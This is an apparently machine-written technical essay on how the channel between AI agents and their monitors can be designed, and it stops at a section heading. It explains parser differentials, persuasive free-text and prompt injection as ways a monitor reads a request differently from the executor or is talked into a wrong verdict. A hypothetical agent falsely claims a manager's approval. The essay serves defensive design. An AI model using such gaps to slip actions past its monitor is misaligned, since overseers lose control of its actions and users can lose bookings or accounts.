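# Narrow, formally parseable channels between AI agents and the monitors that check them

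## Requests, monitors and messages that two programs read differently

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a company's database. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *request* (developers usually say "tool call") that names an action and gives its arguments. A separate program, the *executor*, carries out the action. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them, so many systems put a *monitor* between the agent and the executor. The monitor may be a set of fixed rules, a trained classifier or a second language model. It receives the request and returns a *verdict*, which in the simplest design is "allow" or "refuse".

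This arrangement assumes that the monitor and the executor interpret each message the same way. They are different programs, often written by different companies in different programming languages, and placing one before the other doesn't make them agree. If the monitor reads a request as one action and the executor reads it as another, the check fails even though each program works as its developers intended. If the monitor is a language model, the text of a request may also lead it to the wrong verdict. Both are problems with the *channel*, the set of messages that one component can send to another, and people who build agents disagree about what it should look like.

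### The path of a request

Suppose a hotel chain lets an agent answer its customers' mail. A customer with two reservations, numbers 4471 and 4472, writes to cancel the first and keep the second. The agent has a tool that cancels reservations, and the chain has a rule: the agent may cancel only what the customer asked it to cancel. The monitor enforces the rule. In JSON, a common text notation for named values, the agent's request might look like this:

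`{"action": "cancel_reservation", "reservation": 4471, "reason": "guest called;4472 stays"}`

The last argument is a *free-text field*, a part of the message that may hold any string. Products differ in the details, but on a typical route several programs read this one line before the room is free again:

1. The model emits tokens, which are short pieces of text. The provider's server joins them up, looks for the markers that set a tool call off from ordinary prose, and splits what lies between them into the name of a tool and its arguments.
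2. The provider's interface packs the result into a reply. The agent framework, the program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools, parses that reply.
3. Some interfaces deliver the arguments as a finished data structure. Others deliver them as a string of JSON inside the JSON of the reply, and then the framework has to parse again.
4. The framework writes the request out for the monitor. A rule engine parses it into fields. A language model receives it as part of a prompt and uses no parser at all; it infers from the text what the request would do.
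5. The verdict is a message too, and the framework parses it to find out whether it may go on.
6. If it may, the framework writes the request out once more and sends it to the executor, here the server of the booking system, which parses it.
7. The executor builds a database command from the arguments, and the database parses that command. Had the tool been a shell, the shell would have split a command line into words at this point.

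Each program that passes the request on usually rewrites it from its own data structure, so the monitor and the executor may not receive the same bytes. A separate problem can arise in step 5, where the monitor's verdict may arrive late or in a form the framework cannot parse. A system that then refuses the action *fails closed*, and one that goes ahead *fails open*.

### A toy message with two readings

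A *grammar* is a finite set of rules that fixes which strings are valid messages and how each divides into parts. A *parser* is code that checks a string against a grammar and turns it into a data structure. To see how two parsers can come apart, give the hotel a simpler notation than JSON, with semicolons between the parts. Three rules are enough:

- A request is the word `cancel`, a semicolon, a number, a semicolon and a note.
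- A number is one or more digits.
- A note is any run of characters that contains no semicolon.

Now the agent sends `cancel;4471;guest called;4472 stays`. The monitor splits the message at the first two semicolons and treats the rest as a note. It finds one cancellation, of 4471, with a harmless note attached, and allows it. The executor splits the message at every semicolon and treats any piece that begins with a digit as a reservation number, so it cancels both 4471 and 4472. The customer loses a room that the agent meant to keep, even though the agent's note was honest and nobody attacked the system.

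A case like this, in which two parsers give the same bytes different meanings, is called a *parser differential*. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith first model it formally as two parsers that accept the same language but build different parse trees from some string in it. They then show real cases that don't fit this model, because both parsers accept a string that the format doesn't allow and interpret it differently. The toy message is one of these cases, since its note breaks the third rule.

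The remedy is *full recognition*, in which a program checks the whole message against its grammar before acting on any part. Had the monitor and the executor both done this, both would have rejected the message, and the agent would have had to rewrite its note without the semicolon. A rule about what is forbidden can't replace this check. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a Thales communications module whose code tested incoming file paths against a set of forbidden ones but assumed that every path was well formed, so a malformed path could pass the test and still take effect. Checking that each path was well formed before checking whether it was allowed would have stopped this. The article belongs to language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a school of thought that treats every input format as a formal language.

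Full recognition has two limits that matter for agents. First, it helps only if both programs use the same grammar. If the monitor's developer had written the third rule as "any run of characters", the monitor would have recognised the toy message in full and allowed it, and the outcome would have depended on the executor alone. Second, a valid message can still do harm. Ali and colleagues describe a correctly formatted Android wallpaper that sent some phones into an endless cycle of restarts in 2020 because the colour values of one pixel overflowed a calculation.

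Most differentials have mundane causes. Ali and Smith sort known cases by origin and find plain programming errors, disagreements about where a field ends, ambiguous specifications, and differences in how programs convert a message to its *canonical form*, the single permitted way to write it down. One of their examples has the same layout as an agent with a monitor. Android used a Java parser to verify an application package and a C++ parser to unpack it. The verifier read a length field as a signed number and could take a large value for a negative one, so the system could verify one stretch of bytes and install another. The video-calling service Zoom passed chat messages through two XML parsers, one on its server and one in the recipient's program. (XML marks the parts of a document with nested tags.) The parsers handled an invalid sequence in the underlying character encoding differently,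 and so they found different beginnings and ends for the messages. An agent's request has similar layers, with JSON inside JSON and a database command at the end.

### Intrusion detectors and the machines they guarded

Network intrusion detectors of the 1990s were monitors much like those that check AI agents. They sat outside the traffic's path, searched copies of it for the patterns of known attacks, and had to predict from the packets alone how the receiving machine would interpret them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that no detector could do this reliably, because the packets do not carry enough information. Some operating systems accept a packet with a bad checksum, the number that reveals damage in transit, and others discard it. A machine that has run out of memory drops packets that the detector has already counted as delivered.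 So even a detector with a complete list of the operating systems on its network would sometimes reconstruct conversations that never took place and miss real ones.

To see how much this mattered in practice, Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with a single well-known attack on web servers, which every product recognised in its ordinary form. They then ran up to 25 more tests on each product, varying how the data travelled, and sent the traffic to a real machine to see what a receiver would reconstruct. None of the four products could reassemble a packet that had been split into fragments. Ptacek and Newsham warn against ranking the products by number of failures, since one bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests.

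Two of their smaller findings apply to monitors more generally. RealSecure used one component to recognise attacks and another to replay connections for a human administrator, and the two handled the same traffic differently, so an administrator checking an alarm could see a different version of events from the one that triggered it. SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four products, verifying checksums and recording nothing from a connection that had not opened properly, yet it still reassembled overlapping data differently from the receiving machine. The passive design also failed open, since the network kept running unguarded when a detector crashed.

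Three years later, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed a repair in *Network Intrusion Detection*. They separated the problems that better programming could fix from those it could not. A developer can add code for a part of a protocol that the detector doesn't handle, but no amount of programming will let the detector determine how a particular machine resolves a conflict that the specification leaves open, or whether a packet will travel far enough to reach that machine.

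They considered three ways of living with the ambiguity:

- Running a detector on every machine removes the guesswork, but it gives up the chief attraction of watching a whole site cheaply from a few points.
- A database of how each system behaves would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application on the site.
- Following all possible readings at once works while there are few of them. In their example eight packets offer two versions of each of four characters, which already makes sixteen readings, and the number doubles with every further conflict.

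Handley and colleagues proposed a *normaliser*, a device that rewrites traffic in transit so that only one reading remains. For example, where two packets offer different data for the same position, the normaliser can replace the later version with the earlier one, so that the detector and the receiving machine get the same data. They worked through the protocols field by field and found more than 70 such corrections. Some have side effects. Raising the counter that limits how far a packet may travel removes one ambiguity for the detector but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on that counter. The normaliser also has to store details of each connection, and an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. Because traffic passes through it, it can fail closed, blocking traffic when it fails, though an attacker may then use this to cut off legitimate connections. They also describe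 an ambiguity in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, that normalisation cannot resolve.

They had to accommodate every machine already on the internet and follow a specification that no single site could change. A company that deploys an agent is in a better position because it can often choose both the format of the request and the programs that read it.

### Certificate names

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The site's operator requests one from a certificate authority, and the request contains a structured name with many possible parts, such as city and organisation. The authority can verify only one of these, the *common name*, which holds the site's address. Typically it looks up the registered contacts for that address and asks them by email whether the applicant is legitimate.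 The browser later compares the signed name with the site it has reached. In the terms used for agents, the authority is the monitor, its signature is the verdict, and the browser is the program that acts on the message.

An applicant could put several common names into one certificate request. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) compared how the main programs handled this. OpenSSL, a widely used library, returned only the first name, while Internet Explorer's library accepted every name and Firefox's accepted only the last. An authority could therefore verify one address correctly and still sign a certificate that a browser would accept for someone else's. The programs also differed in which numeric codes they took to identify a common name and which character they took to end one. The summary that OpenSSL printed for inspection was also unreliable, because in its default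 mode the text of one field could look like the start of another.

Ali and Smith conclude from this work that an ambiguous specification can produce vulnerabilities between parsers that each comply with the standard, so it is hard to say which program was wrong. That also made the repair awkward. Kaminsky and colleagues described the problem as "smeared across" browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities, and drew up a table of who had to act on what. Library maintainers had work to do on each of the naming faults. For several of these faults, browser makers and certificate authorities first had to settle a policy and measure their exposure. Output modes that mark special characters unmistakably could already fix the misleading printout, but users had to know to switch them on.

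Ali and Smith recount that Sassaman and others in the same circle proposed a more general remedy, in which designers restrict their formats to a class of languages simple enough that an algorithm can decide whether two parsers accept the same inputs. This idea became part of LangSec's theory. Sassaman's group also proposed a test that needs no theory, in which two parsers are given the same input and the trees they build are compared.

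### Two parsers in one library

The most recent of the three cases involved only one program. Single sign-on lets people log in once, with an identity provider, and then use other services without entering another password. Under SAML, one standard for this, the provider sends each service an XML document stating who the user is. The document passes through the user's browser, so the service has to verify a signature before trusting it. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) describes how that verification failed in ruby-saml, a library used by several popular products.

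GitHub was thinking of adopting the library and had invited outside researchers to examine it. One of them and a member of GitHub's security team both noticed that the library's signature validation function used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. The developers had apparently added Nokogiri because it could put XML into canonical form, which REXML could not.

The harm came from how ruby-saml divided the checking of SAML signatures between two parsers, Nokogiri and REXML. Checking a signature takes two steps. The service computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the statement about the user and compares it with a hash recorded in the document. It then verifies the signature over the part of the document that contains the recorded hash. ruby-saml took the statement and the signed part from Nokogiri, and the recorded hash and the signature from REXML. If the parsers read a document differently,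 both checks could succeed even though the hash used in the first was not the one covered by the signature in the second. Someone who held one valid signature from an organisation could then log in as any of its users.

The maintainer considered removing one parser but found that this would break software already built on the library, so version 1.18.0, released in March 2025, kept both. According to GitHub, the deeper fault was that the two comparisons were not linked. If the code had taken the recorded hash from the signed part it had already extracted, the library would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. Checking the errors that Nokogiri recorded but did not raise would have blocked at least one working attack, but would not have removed the difference between the parsers.

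Partial repairs worked poorly here. The researchers sent two reports eight days apart, and the second made the mitigations planned for the first useless. The maintainers also released version 1.12.4, for an older series of the library, on the same day as the main fix, according to the release history on ecosyste.ms. Nine months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) listed 1.12.4 as still vulnerable to an authentication bypass because its fix was incomplete. Version 1.18.0 was unaffected.

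GitHub's diagnosis is probably more useful for agent design than the bug itself. Designers can try to make two parsers agree on every input, which is difficult, or they can have the program that acts take its data only from the object that the check approved. The hotel's executor would then receive the monitor's parsed result (one action and one reservation number) and would not need to read the original string.

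### Persuasion, and four views of the channel

An argument made no difference to the intrusion detector, the certificate authority's software or the signature check, but many monitors are now language models, and the text in the reason field of a cancellation may change their verdict. Suppose the agent asks to cancel reservation 4472, which the customer wanted to keep, and gives as its reason that the duty manager has approved the change. Every parser on the route reads this message the same way, as a cancellation of reservation 4472 with a string as the reason. If the monitor allows the request, it has read it correctly but judged it wrongly. The claim of approval may come from the agent, which has a task to finish, or from an outsider whose email the agent has read. Hidden instructions from outsiders that divert a model from its task are called *prompt injection*.

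Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the other. A grammar that gives every message exactly one reading still lets a persuasive sentence through, because any sentence is valid in a free-text field. Deleting the field removes the sentence, but the two programs can still read the reservation number differently. The failures also need different tests. A developer can look for differentials by feeding the same messages to two parsers and comparing the output, without judging which messages are dangerous. Testing for persuasion requires cases where the right verdict is already known, because there is no second reading to compare. A monitor that is a language model is vulnerable to both failures, because it can be persuaded and also has to predict what the executor will do with a given text, as the intrusion detectors had to predict the behaviour of machines they could not inspect.

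People favour four ways of building the channel, depending on which failure they think matters more and what they think can realistically be prevented. Some would write requests in a small formal language, so that every program on the path can check a whole message and read it the same way. Others would limit what a trusted model receives from untrusted sources to typed values, such as a date, a reservation number or a choice from a fixed list. A third group thinks that no format can capture whether an action is appropriate, and would have a language model judge the meaning of the request from a record trimmed of the text most likely to sway the model. A fourth group would have the monitor judge effects, such as which reservations are about to disappear from the database, whatever the message said.

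## The view that requests should use a small formal language

The first group wants every request to belong to a formal language simple enough that any program on the route can check a whole message before acting on it. Its arguments come from LangSec. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) contains the fullest early statement of them, and covers network protocols, file formats and databases. Others have since applied the arguments to agents, in languages for messages and for the rules a monitor enforces.

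### A recogniser in every program

Any program that takes input has to separate the messages it should act on from those it should reject. LangSec calls the code that does this a *recogniser*, and its founders insist that it exists whether or not anyone designed it. In the hotel's booking server, it might consist of a test for digits in one function, a length limit in another, and a database error when both miss something. No one can list the messages such a server accepts, so no one can predict what it will do with a message its programmers did not foresee.

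Sassaman and colleagues derive two rules. The first is that the input language and the code that reads it should be no more complex than the task requires. They treat computing power as a kind of permission. If a format for cancelling reservations also allows nested formulas, it gives outsiders computing power that no honest customer needs. The second rule is that programs that exchange messages should parse any given input in the same way. LangSec has condensed the programme into a page of slogans, which opens with "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

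Requiring requests to use a small formal language goes against Postel's law, an old custom of internet engineering that programmers should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues think the custom made systems more interoperable but made parsing less consistent. Rejecting malformed requests is probably less disruptive for agents than for most software, because a model that receives an error message can rewrite its request.

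LangSec's founders also had a low opinion of monitors, such as intrusion detectors, that guard a fragile program. Whether the monitor and the program always interpret a message the same way may be *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. The founders argued that adding a monitor replaces one unsolvable problem with another and leaves the program as fragile as before. LangSec therefore doesn't support putting a monitor in front of whatever tools an agent happens to have. Its advice is to narrow the language first, until a monitor can check it.

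Their own example of such narrowing is Dejector, a 2005 tool that checks queries to PostgreSQL databases. The developer collects an application's legitimate queries, and Dejector deletes every rule in PostgreSQL's grammar that none of them uses. A parser generator turns the remaining rules into a recogniser, which rejects any query with a different structure. Dejector starts from PostgreSQL's own grammar and tokeniser, so it parses SQL the same way the database does, but it works with only one revision of PostgreSQL's parser. Several competing tools relied instead on a generic SQL grammar, or on recognisers too weak to follow SQL's nested parentheses.

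### From regular expressions to programs

What counts as a simple language depends on the memory a machine needs to recognise it. The ranking goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in the 1950s, and Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), describe the many classes that researchers have added since. Five matter here:

- A *regular* language needs a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The hotel's semicolon notation is regular, as is any format that a regular expression can describe completely. Such a machine cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth.
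- A *deterministic context-free* language also needs a stack, a pile of notes of which the machine can reach only the top one. The machine adds a note at each opening bracket and removes it at the matching closing bracket. It never has more than one possible move, so it reads the message in one pass and finds one structure.
- A *context-free* language in general may force the machine to guess, and its grammar may give one message several structures.
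- In a *context-sensitive* language, the value of one part can determine the structure of another. The usual case is a length field, a number that states how many characters belong to the next part.
- At the top are *Turing-complete* inputs, in which the message is itself a program.

An ambiguous context-free grammar is easy to write by accident. Suppose the hotel allowed conditional requests such as `if paid then if late then refund else cancel`. The word `else` could belong to either `if`. When the guest has not paid, the request does nothing under one reading and cancels the reservation under the other.

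A program can quickly check that a Python script is well formed, but no program can determine in general how a script will behave when it runs. So even if an agent's scripts parse perfectly, a monitor can't always tell what they will do. The slogans about Turing-complete inputs don't always distinguish between form and behaviour.

Length fields are awkward for LangSec because most network protocols have them and no context-free grammar can express them. Lucas and colleagues describe the calc-regular languages, a class from 2017 that handles length fields and can still be parsed in time proportional to the message's length. But the class can't handle arbitrary nesting with several kinds of bracket. Whether a format is tractable therefore doesn't depend only on whether it is regular or context-free.

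### What an algorithm can decide

LangSec sets its limit at deterministic context-free languages mainly because of the properties of more complex languages. In this table, "Yes" means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

| Class | Is this message valid? | Does this grammar allow two structures for one message? | Do two grammars accept the same messages? | Does one accept everything the other accepts? |
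|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes, in time proportional to length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Yes, in time proportional to length | Never, if the grammar is deterministic | Yes | No |
| Context-free in general | Yes, in time up to the cube of the length | No | No | No |
| Context-sensitive | Yes, but the time can grow exponentially | No | No | No |
| Turing-complete | No | No | No | No |

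The question in the fourth column was a famous open problem for deterministic languages until Géraud Sénizergues proved that the answer is "yes". Bratus, one of LangSec's founders, had results of this kind in mind when he called context-free languages a "sweet spot of predictability" in *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020).

The result is of little direct use to developers, though. Jančar (2018), in *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars*, notes that the best known upper limit on the running time is a tower of exponentials that grows taller with the input. Nobody has proved that the problem is that hard, but no practical general method is known. The theorem also applies to grammars, whereas most parsers are hand-written code, and no algorithm can decide in general which messages an arbitrary program accepts. LangSec therefore advises developers to have a tool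 generate both parsers from one grammar, so that nobody needs to compare them.

The last column gets less attention but may matter more for agents. A monitor usually enforces a narrower language than the executor accepts, and its developer would like to know that every message it lets through is valid for the executor, a property called containment. *Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs* (2014) lists containment as undecidable for deterministic context-free languages, so LangSec's preferred class doesn't provide this guarantee. Dejector gets containment by construction because it only deletes rules. Another option is a *visibly pushdown* language, a stricter class in which each symbol by itself determines whether the machine adds a note to the stack, removes one or leaves the stack unchanged. Containment is decidable for this class, provided both languages classify the symbols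 in the same way.

These undecidability results concern messages of unlimited length, which no real system accepts. Lucas and colleagues concede that most practical formats are finite, and that a program could in principle look each message up in a list. The list would have more entries than the universe has atoms. Undecidability is best taken as a sign that general methods no longer work, and it doesn't show that a particular pair of parsers disagrees.

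Developers can still test whether parsers disagree. In 2020 Bratus told Farrow that the field had no effective way to find parser differentials by *fuzzing*, or feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs. There has been some progress since. In an abstract for LangSec's annual workshop (LangSec, 2026), Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas describe a fuzzer for pickle, a Python format that often holds machine-learning models. They wrote a grammar for the format because it had no specification, and found 14 new discrepancies among Python's three pickle implementations, four of them serious enough to undermine security scanners.

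### Seven recurring errors

Besides its theory, LangSec has a list of habits to avoid. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) sorts input-handling bugs into seven types, so that a code reviewer can report something more definite than a bad feeling. The first is called *shotgun parsing*, because the programmer fires many checks at the input and hopes that one will hit. The hotel cases below are illustrations.

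| Error | What it might look like at the hotel | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing: checks scattered through the processing code | The server frees the room, then finds that the date is malformed | Validate the whole message in a separate step first |
| Input code with more power than it needs | The code that reads reservation numbers can also evaluate formulas | Let it only read, validate and convert |
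| A language more complex than deterministic context-free | One line is valid only if it agrees with a total elsewhere in the message | Nest each part inside whatever it depends on |
| Differing interpretations | The monitor finds one cancellation and the server two | Generate the parsers from one clear specification |
| Incomplete specification | Nobody has written down which characters a note may contain | Define the content, length and place of every field |
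| Overloaded field | Reservation number 0 means "all reservations" | Add a separate field |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | The server supplies a missing quotation mark and carries on | Reject the message, or change the specification |

Momot and colleagues assessed how much these errors matter by reviewing the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, the cryptography library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that a design free of the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. Thirteen of those 35 seemed mainly due to shotgun parsing and eleven to processing invalid input. They attributed none to an overly complex language.

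These are retrospective judgements about one library by people who advocate the method, so the total should be treated with some caution. The breakdown is more informative, and it supports the advice to check everything first and reject what fails. It doesn't support the advice about language classes, though another project might have produced a different mix. Choosing the right class also doesn't guarantee readable code. The web server Nginx read part of its input with a hand-written finite-state machine, the kind of weak recogniser LangSec recommends, but its developers had mixed the states for different parts of the grammar. A bug there went unnoticed until 2013, although programmers had understood a very similar one in Apache, another web server, since 2002.

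### Model outputs as input

In 2025, von Hippel and Miyazono extended the argument to language models in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*. They pointed out that developers were adding tool use to their products, along with *structured output*, in which a model returns data in a fixed shape such as a JSON object. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, found structured outputs in about 21.2% of its customers' requests and tool calls in 32.7%, with little overlap.

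Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed founders of AI start-ups, but received only five responses and call the results anecdotal. Four of the five used structured outputs or small special-purpose languages, and one had written a parser for the purpose. Four expressed concern about security.

Their worry about structured outputs is that developers extend the parsers feature by feature, as customers ask, and run them alongside the main application without isolation. An outsider who can influence what the model writes can then reach any flaw in the parser. Such a parser has to assume nothing about its input, and it should return a clear error so that the model can try again. Some code did the opposite and forced an invalid reply into the expected shape, leaving some values undefined, which is the last error in Momot and colleagues' list. (Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens while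 the model writes, attacks the problem from the other end.)

For tool use, they want a system that can enforce rules such as "the database tool never deletes data" or "the weather tool makes no more than 100 queries per second". They criticise tools that run whatever SQL the model writes without first restricting it to a safe sublanguage. Dejector's method would help with that. But no grammar for single messages can enforce the limit on weather queries, because each query is valid on its own and only the number of queries breaks the rule. Enforcing it requires a monitor that keeps track of earlier queries, so the title of their paper is a little too strong.

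### CBCL, a message language for agents

The most thorough attempt to build what LangSec recommends is the Common Business Communication Language, which O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, designed for messages between agents. It writes every message as nested lists in parentheses. There are eight core message types, among them `tell`, `ask`, `reply`, `ok` and `error`. Since eight types can't cover every trade, agents can define further ones in a *dialect* and send the definition to each other as an ordinary message. Modelled on O'Connor's example for tracking shipments, a dialect for the hotel might look like this:

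```
(meta (define hotel (cbcl) @chain
  (:resource-requirements
    ((max-depth 16) (max-expansion-size 4096)
     (verification-time 1000)))
  (extend cancel-reservation (number &key reason)
    (tell @booking
      (cancellation :reservation number :reason reason)
      :domain hotel))))
```

The `extend` clause introduces a message type, `cancel-reservation`, with a number and an optional reason, and gives the core message that it stands for. Before an agent installs the dialect, it checks three rules:

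- R1 forbids recursion. No new message type may refer to itself, directly or through others, so replacing types with their definitions always comes to an end.
- R2 sets limits. A dialect must declare its maximum nesting depth (at most 64), the size of its expanded messages (at most 8,192 characters) and its verification time (at most one second).
- R3 protects the core. No dialect may redefine any of the eight core types, so `tell` means the same to everyone.

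The agent can now send the cancellation from the earlier example:

`(lang hotel (cancel-reservation 4471 :reason "guest called;4472 stays"))`

The receiving program first turns the characters into a tree. The outer list has three parts: the word `lang`, the name `hotel` and an inner list. The inner list holds the message type, the integer 4471, the label `:reason` and one string. The semicolon that caused trouble in the toy notation sits inside the quotation marks and separates nothing. The program then classifies the message by its first word, finds the hotel dialect and substitutes the values into the definition, once only. The result is a core message that it can deliver:

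`(tell @booking (cancellation :reservation 4471 :reason "guest called;4472 stays") :domain hotel)`

New vocabulary could break the guarantee, because the union of two deterministic context-free languages isn't always deterministic context-free. CBCL avoids this by requiring every dialect message to begin with `lang` and a dialect name that is unique among those installed on the agent. Those two words determine which rules apply, so the language stays deterministic however many dialects the agent installs.

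O'Connor proved this and much else about the design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Of the 176 theorems, 51 concern writing messages out in a form that reads back correctly, and 50 concern staying within the deterministic class. Another 35 cover the parsers, and 23 cover the three rules. The remaining 17 cover the processing steps as a whole, the basic data types and the installation of dialects. Together, the theorems show that the model of the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the trees the message grammar allows, and that a dialect that breaks a rule can't be installed.

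The Lean proofs don't cover the version that people would run, which is about 11,000 lines of Rust. O'Connor tests that version against a parser extracted from the proofs, which is good evidence that the two agree but not proof, and acknowledges that implementations may still differ over details such as Unicode. The design also doesn't cover how cryptographic keys are distributed or what a tool does with a message after receiving it. The largest limit, as O'Connor says, is that CBCL guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement".

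Dialects also exclude some useful checks by design. A dialect can't add up the items on an invoice, compare one field with another or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier message. In the hotel example, application code would have to check that reservation 4471 belongs to the customer who wrote in.

O'Connor overstates CBCL's advantages in two places. The first is a comparison with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. O'Connor rates MCP as Turing-complete because its tools may run arbitrary code, but rates CBCL only on its parser and its handling of definitions, leaving out the tools. Measuring both the same way would close much of the gap. The second is the claim that CBCL's design addresses prompt injection because its parser never confuses instructions with data. This is true of the parser, but a `tell` message can carry any sentence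 in quotation marks, and a language model that receives the message will read that sentence.

The Rust version checks a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. The evaluation covers proofs, attacks on the parser and timing. It doesn't include language models writing CBCL to get work done, and CBCL's practical value for agents is therefore still an open question.

### Cedar and rules over typed requests

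A company can keep the messages in JSON and write the monitor's rules in a small formal language. The main example is Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes its parts. A *schema* lists the kinds of people, actions and resources that exist and the type of every attribute. A policy is a set of rules, each of which permits or forbids a combination of who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to. A `when` clause adds a condition, and an `unless` clause adds an exception.

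A Cedar rule for the hotel could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"mail-desk",
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource
)
when { context.requested.contains(context.input.reservation) }
unless { context.checked_in };
```

Here `requested` is the set of reservation numbers that the customer has ticked on a web form, and `checked_in` comes from the booking system. Only `input` comes from the agent. If the customer ticked 4471, the monitor allows the agent to cancel 4471. It refuses a request to cancel 4472, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. No condition refers to the free-text reason, so the verdict would be the same even if the agent claimed there that the duty manager had approved the change. This is the strongest argument for typed rules, because it addresses persuasion as well as differences between parsers.

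It depends on where `requested` comes from. In the original example the customer wrote an email, and something has to turn that email into a set of numbers. If the agent's own model does this, the rule compares the agent's request with the agent's own account of what the customer wanted. If another model does it, a misleading email may mislead that model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in a rule about bulk discounts, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter and the quantity comes from the model.

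Like LangSec's message formats, Cedar gives up expressive power to gain predictability. It has no loops and keeps no state, so evaluation always finishes, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. A program can also translate a policy into a mathematical formula and check it for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything or one that can never apply. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a second condition to an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 such items now goes through, even though the edit looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive.

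Companies can already buy a service that does this, which became generally available in March 2026 according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service generates the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, intercepts each call at a gateway and evaluates the call before the tool runs. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always refuse. The service doesn't check calls that bypass the gateway.

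Writing the rules is laborious, and in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models do it. They used a policy of 88 rules that other researchers had written for agents that handle electronic medical records. Those researchers had turned 23 of the rules into code by hand. One model translated the policy into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and a second model judged whether the translation was faithful. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs against the translated policy.

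The Cedar version covered more of the policy than the hand-written code. On hostile tasks, it blocked all 99 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but on ordinary tasks it also blocked 253 of 259 such runs. The agents may well have broken the rules in those runs, since the policy requires confirmation before every change. But the experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether agents could still do their work. A monitor that refused every change would have scored slightly better. According to comments in the published schema, the rules still searched for text patterns inside a string of JSON. Mondl and colleagues had declared typed versions of the actions but weren't using them yet, so the experiment provides little evidence about typed rules.

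Because Cedar keeps no state, it can't by itself enforce rules such as "look up the patient before changing the record" or "send this once". In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a policy language that can enforce such rules. Its monitor records how often the agent has used each permission and which operation produced each value. A rule can require, for example, that the agent send a report at most once, that the text come from a step that removes private fields, and that the address come from a designated directory.

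Rules are harder to maintain when the monitor has memory. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete B once, a second lets it delete A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover A too, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. It could also delete A twice, which nobody intended. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such revisions and tested it on 51 that they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one.

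They verified the core of the monitor in Lean but still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes requests to the core as JSON. They also note that the monitor can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. When they left out the requirement on the source of the text, the monitor let the agent send Alice unrelated public material. AWS doesn't rely on typed rules alone. In June, it announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that customers can add checks for prompt injection and exposed personal data to the same policy layer.

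### Same strings, different meanings

LangSec's central theorem is about whether two grammars accept the same messages, but a monitor also needs both parsers to give each message the same meaning. Suppose the hotel lets managers write `cancel all except 4471 except 4472`. One parser groups from the left. It takes all reservations, removes 4471, then removes 4472, so both guests keep their rooms. Another groups from the right. It first reduces "4471 except 4472" to 4471 and spares only that reservation, so the second guest loses the room. Each parser can follow a deterministic grammar, and the language is regular, the simplest class in the table. Both parsers accept exactly the same messages, so a test of equivalence would not detect the difference.

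Lucas and colleagues therefore distinguish equality of accepted strings from *structural equivalence*, which requires two grammars to produce the same parse trees and which they consider more useful for security. Structural equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, whereas equality of strings is not. This weakens LangSec's usual reason for stopping at deterministic languages, but there is still a case for them. Two parsers that share an ambiguous grammar can choose different trees for the same message, as with the stray `else`, while a deterministic grammar allows only one tree for each message.

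Two programs can build identical parse trees from a message and still act differently. Both may parse `03-04` as two numbers joined by a hyphen, but one may interpret it as 3 April and the other as 4 March. The monitor may look up reservation 4471 at the Lisbon hotel while the executor cancels 4471 in Porto. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, which they regard as a matter of program correctness rather than parsing. O'Connor offers a partial remedy in which whoever writes a CBCL dialect can attach examples, each pairing a message with its intended expansion, and a receiving agent can run them before it claims to support the dialect. That would catch a wrongly written definition, but not two programs that expand the message identically and then act on different reservations.

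## The view that only typed values should reach a trusted model

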